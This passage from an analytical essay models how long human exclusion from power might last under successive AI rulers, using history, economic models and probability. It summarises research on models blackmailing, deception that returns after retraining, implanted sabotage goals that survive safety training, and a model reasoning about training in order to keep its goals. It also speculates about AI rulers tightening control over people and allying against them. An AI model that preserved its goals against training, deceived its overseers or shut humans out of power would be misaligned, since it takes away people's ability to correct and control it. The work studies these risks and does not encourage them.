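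Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used different situations, because the models had mostly learned how to behave in one kind of scenario.

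Training carried over better when the researchers used conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model improved as much on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also did better in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

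These results suggest that designers can give models values that generalize beyond the training examples, but that doing so takes care. Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Subtle differences in training can also have large effects. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

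Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a good deal of science fiction about AI systems behaving badly. If so, when AI rulers fail to pass on their goals, their successors' goals would also change in a particular direction. The successors might fall back on their own early training data, which after centuries of AI rule could be mostly records of a world in which humans had no power.

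Later training can also weaken earlier values. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model was trained not to deceive people, but its deceptive actions increased again after further training that rewarded only performance. In another of their experiments, safety training suppressed a hidden goal of sabotage the researchers had implanted, but certain prompts could still bring it back. If AI rulers trained their successors only for results, scruples about excluding people from power might fade in the same way. An old goal might also survive training meant to remove it.

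Some models already consider how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that during ordinary tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out what its training would reward.

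The goals that GLM-5.3 protected seemed to be ones it believed its developers wanted. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals and act on them later. This reasoning makes a system's goals less likely to drift, since the system resists changes to them, but it also makes it harder for the system to pass its goals on to a successor, because a successor whose goals had already gone wrong could hide them from the system training it.

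### What a system that expects drift would do

A ruling AI system that knew its goals might not last would have to plan for that possibility. It might tighten its control over people, particularly when a successor was about to replace it, since people would then have their best chance to interfere. But tighter control over people wouldn't help if the goals changed through the system's own learning or because the successor was badly designed.

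Waiting before building a successor is often a better response. Suppose a secure system expects to prove theorems for a billion years. A thousand years of tests would take only a millionth of that time, so the tests are worthwhile if they reduce the chance that the system loses its goal by more than one in a million. A system with rivals can't wait that long, because a competitor growing by 3 per cent a year would be about nineteen times its former size after a century. So goals are more likely to drift where several systems compete than where one rules without serious competitors.

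The system could also keep humans as a check on its successors. As discussed earlier, an AI system that can learn what people know without giving them authority has no need to share power, unless it expects to ignore good advice. A system that expects its goals to drift expects this of its later self. A human veto might stop a successor that ignored advice because it no longer cared about theorems.

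Archived copies of an AI system would usually guard its goals better than people would, because the copies would share those goals. But the copies might all have the same flaw, and humans, whose minds work differently, might notice it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would make the system fail completely if uncaught, and people with a veto over the system's successors would catch it half the time. The veto would then raise the system's chance of success from 95 to 97.5 per cent. However, people might use the veto to impose their own goals. If the chance of that is above about 2.6 per cent, the system does better without giving them a veto.

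People who had lived under an AI system's rule would probably be more tempted than that to change its goals. The system might still accept the risk if people wanted much the same things it did, or if it could let them block a change to its goals but not choose new ones. Even this veto would give humans a share of decisive power.

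## How long exclusion lasts when goals keep changing

The premise that no handover ever lets humans back into power (Continuity) is a strong assumption, because AI systems that rule for long enough may go through many handovers.

### Small chances over many handovers

Suppose humans have a small chance of regaining decisive power at each handover, either because the new rulers want them to or because the old rulers lose control of events. Nobody knows how large this chance would be, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

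As with goals drawn at random, if each handover has an independent 1 per cent chance of returning humans to power, the chance that they return at least once in 100 handovers is about 63 per cent, and the chance that they stay out throughout is about 37 per cent. If the chance at each handover is smaller, it takes more handovers to reach the same total.

| Chance of readmission at each handover | Within 100 handovers | Within 1,000 handovers |
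|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the chance that humans return to power in any given period to a tenth makes exclusion last ten times as long on average, but doesn't make it permanent. If that chance never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, humans will almost certainly return eventually.

But handovers might not be independent. Suppose AI systems form lineages, in which each system inherits its predecessor's attitude to human power. In 1 per cent of lineages the systems always readmit humans, and in the rest they never do. The chance of readmission at the first handover is still 1 per cent, but later handovers don't raise the overall chance, so 99 per cent of lineages exclude humans for good.

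Successors would probably inherit a good deal from their predecessors without copying them exactly, so reality is likely to fall between these two cases. The record so far would give some evidence of which case is closer. If an observer starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, and humans are still excluded after 100 handovers, the probability that each handover is an independent chance falls from 50 per cent to 0.37/(0.37 + 0.99), or about 27 per cent. The observer should therefore expect exclusion to continue for longer if it has already lasted a long time.

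How many years exclusion lasts depends on how often handovers happen. If each handover has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending exclusion, it lasts a century on average with a handover every year, and a million years with one every 10,000 years. Forethought points out that AI systems can think much faster than people, which could speed up wars and shifts of power until people saw a lot of turmoil in a single year.

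But AI could also remove many of the things that have brought down governments. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Coups usually need soldiers to support them or at least not to intervene, and loyal AI soldiers would do neither. AI rulers also wouldn't grow old and die, though this may matter less than it seems. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. And rulers who can't pass on their goals still have a succession problem, even if they never die.

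### If humans could lose power again

Humans who regained power might not keep it. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of regaining it at each handover, and a 20 per cent chance of losing it again at each handover after that. Their periods in power last five handovers on average, separated by periods of exclusion that last 100. In the long run they hold power for

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 5 per cent

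of the time, counted in handovers. If the chance of losing power again is only 0.1 per cent, each period in power lasts 1,000 handovers on average, and the share rises to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91 per cent.

Continuity is false in both cases, and the chance of readmission is the same. But in the first case, most generations of people would live and die without power, much as they would if exclusion were permanent.

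Some changes might be impossible to reverse. Forethought argues that drift may end when some system becomes both able and willing to stop it. Suppose that at each handover there is a 1 per cent chance that humans regain power for good, and a 0.5 per cent chance that the AI rulers permanently lock in goals that keep humans out. One of these will happen eventually, after about 67 handovers on average, and the probability that humans return first is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or two in three. If the rulers had a 5 per cent chance of locking in their goals, it would be only one in six. A small chance of readmission at each handover is therefore much less likely to bring humans back if the rulers are likely to stop drift soon.

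### Exclusion that nobody maintains

Exclusion can continue under AI rulers who have no reason to keep humans out, partly because restoring human power would take work. The rulers would have to hand over weapons and factories, teach people to run them, and get other AI systems to obey.

Exclusion lasts longer than the share of goals for which it is useless would suggest, because only some of those goals give AI systems a reason to restore human power. Suppose exclusion is useless for 1 in 100 goals, but only a tenth of those goals provide such a reason. If humans can't return without the rulers' help, the chance that they regain power at each independent handover is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the chance over 100 handovers falls from 63 to 10 per cent.

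Exclusion can begin without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that have needed people less, such as those that live off oil revenue, have often been less responsive to them.

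If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Attempts to protect people in one area may weaken them in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

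The same pressures could help keep humans out once AI systems hold decisive power. If a thousand competing AI systems each ran part of the economy, all might come to want humans back in power, but each might still wait for the others to act first.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes a similar trap for people who own AI systems that they can still switch off. Each owner would want the others to switch theirs off first, and would then gain by outcompeting them. People might also become unable to survive switching the systems off, because food, power and medicine would all depend on them and the old ways of providing these would no longer work.

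### Whether people could still come back

If AI rulers neither help people nor stop them, people must regain power by their own efforts, and they may become less able to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work, which could be well before it does. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, suggests that there is a threshold of human expertise below which no institution would find it worthwhile to rebuild what was lost. The evidence is a simulation, which shows how such a threshold could arise but not that one exists.

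If people become less able to regain power over time, their exclusion could become permanent without anyone enforcing it. Suppose people have a 20 per cent chance of regaining power under the first rulers who don't try to stop them, and this chance halves under each set of rulers after that, to 10 per cent, 5 per cent and so on. They would then have only about a 35 per cent chance of ever succeeding. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent, they would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within twenty handovers.

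People might also become more capable. Rulers who ignored them would leave them free to study, build machines and organise, and people who had lost skills could relearn them from old records or from AI systems willing to teach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that if humans have little influence at one time, it does not follow that they can never regain it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of power but, Jedlička argues, none that slows it. People tend to notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the process might branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect economic pressure to undermine political attempts to stop the process, but they think people can still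 intervene.

Jedlička's objection is strongest while people can strike, vote or refuse to fight, and weaker once AI systems have taken over the work and the fighting. Kulveit and colleagues note that revolution has always been people's last resort, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Rulers with no interest in excluding people might not stop unrest, at least until people threatened something the rulers needed.

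### Handovers as openings

AI rulers are most likely to need human help when they are fighting over who rules next. If two factions are almost equally strong, even a weak ally could decide the outcome. *The polarity problem* compares humans in a world of several AI powers to small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. It also warns that humans could become casualties if the AI powers fought a long war.

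*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* takes the opposite view, that AI systems with different goals would ally against people. This is quite plausible if the systems have more to offer one another than people do, or can check one another's promises more easily. Two factions might fight over everything else and still agree not to arm humans.

Even if a faction wanted human allies, it might not share power with them. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with the help of a large army from Tlaxcala, a rival state. The Tlaxcalans received privileges from the Spanish crown, including some self-government, but no share in ruling the empire.

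Several things therefore have to go right for humans. Suppose that rival factions fight over one handover in five, that human help could decide one in ten of those fights, and that in a quarter of these cases a winning faction has to pay for the help with real authority. The chance that a given handover returns a share of decisive power to humans is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent,

which comes to about 39 per cent over 100 independent handovers. If the winners took the authority back immediately half the time, it would be about 22 per cent.

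A faction might also refuse a deal that would help it win. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin explain in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* that institutions can survive because people who would benefit from one change fear that it will lead to others they would like less. An AI faction might not mind humans controlling some of its weapons during a war, but still refuse to allow it because it expects them to use those weapons afterwards to demand a say over its successors.

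Many handovers would give humans no chance to regain power. If a secure system gives its successor control of every factory and weapon before shutting itself down, one of the two is always in charge. But a commenter on GideonF's post suggests that an AI system that has defeated its rivals might give some power back to humans, since sharing it would no longer put the system at a disadvantage. Throughout the struggle, the system would have to keep the goal of humans having power.

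### New rulers and old exclusions

Many new rulers in history have had different aims from their predecessors and still kept most people out of power. In Ethiopia, the Derg, a committee of left-wing soldiers, overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974. It ended the old system of landholding but ruled as a dictatorship. *Why Nations Fail* uses cases like this to illustrate the iron law of oligarchy, which LitCharts describes as the tendency of revolutionaries to create regimes similar to those they overthrew.

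Sierra Leone is another of the book's examples. Before colonial rule, chiefs needed public support to stay in power. The British let them rule for life, which made them answerable to the colonial government instead of their own people. According to LitCharts' *Why Nations Fail*, the government that took over at independence kept the colonial institutions. It did not want to serve Britain, but it could use the same institutions for its own benefit.

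The "iron law of oligarchy" comes from the sociologist Robert Michels, who studied European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War. In *Oligarchy*, he argues that even organisations devoted to democracy end up with a small group in charge, mainly because large organisations need skilled leaders. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, a league's leader had to win four fifths of the vote and get written authority signed by every member before negotiating with employers. As such organisations' work became more complicated, members could no longer supervise it, and control passed to full-time officials.

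Michels describes a cycle in which challengers attack the ruling class in the name of democracy, win, and merge with the old rulers, and then new challengers attack them. He calls it a "cruel game" that will probably never end. If he is right, the needs of the organisation keep most people out of power whatever its leaders believe. A civilisation run by AI systems could be much harder for people to supervise than a trade union. But Michels also thought that education made people better able to control their leaders, and that democracy was worth seeking even if nobody ever fully achieved it.

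These cases support the idea that exclusion can survive a change of goals. They are weaker evidence about AI systems, because human rulers differ less than their ideologies suggest. An emperor and a revolutionary both need money, food and protection from rivals, whereas one AI system's goal might be to prove theorems and the next one's might be only to tend a garden.

### When the rules change but the rulers don't

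Exclusion can also survive a change in the law. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes the power that political institutions give people, such as votes, from the power that comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. In its model, an elite and a much larger group of citizens compete in each period. The side with more combined power chooses the economic rules for that period and the political system for the next.

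The elite has an advantage because it is small. Suppose winning is worth $100 million to either side. A hundred landowners would gain $1 million each, while 100,000 workers would gain only $1,000 each, so each landowner has far more reason to spend on bribes, lobbying or hired gunmen. If the workers get the vote, the landowners can respond by spending more. In some versions of the model, this cancels the effect of the vote completely, and economic rules that favour the elite are just as likely under democracy as before.

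The main example in Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* is the American South after the Civil War. The law freed the slaves and gave freed men the vote, but landowners preserved the plantation economy through violence, restrictions on workers' movement and, before long, laws that took the vote away again. They report that average income in the South fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the war to about half afterwards, and stayed there until the 1940s. By 1900, all but two states outside the South had made schooling compulsory, while in the South only Kentucky had. Latin America shows a similar pattern. Bolivia had eleven constitutions in the nineteenth century but abolished its last official form of forced labour only in 1952.

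The elite in this model consists of the same people throughout, so the model doesn't show what happens when new rulers with new aims take over. It is more useful for judging whether humans who regained some power would keep it. Surprisingly, giving citizens a slightly larger advantage under democracy can make the elite dominate more, because the elite then has more to lose from democracy and spends more to prevent it. But if the advantage is large enough, democracy may become an "absorbing state", one that a society never leaves once it enters.

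The same might be true of humans and AI rulers. A weak veto could alarm the rulers into working around it or abolishing it. Humans would then soon lose power again, as in the example where they held it only 5 per cent of the time. A veto backed by control of weapons or power stations might last. The first return of human power could therefore matter less than how much power humans got at once.

### Exclusions that ended

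Some exclusions have ended for good, or at least for a long time. Britain's elite extended the vote and did not take it back. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law because they needed a skilled population. Both countries became democracies about two generations later. Rulers who need capable people may create a population able to demand power, even if those rulers never intended to share it.

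*Elites and Institutional Persistence* argues that changing institutions requires understanding how a reform will affect elites' preferences, capabilities and strategies. The end of legal exclusion in the American South fits this argument well. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let the federal government send its own officials to register voters, which made it harder for local elites to keep Black citizens off the rolls. By then machines picked most of the cotton, and landowners had less to gain from controlling farm workers. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, too, citizens do better when the elite gains less from repression.

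This example is partly encouraging because it suggests that people can regain power after those who excluded them stop needing their labour. But the Southern landowners did not restore the vote themselves; Black citizens organised and protested for it at great risk, and a stronger government, which had to answer to voters elsewhere, enforced it. Humans under AI rule would have no such government to appeal to unless another AI power took their side.
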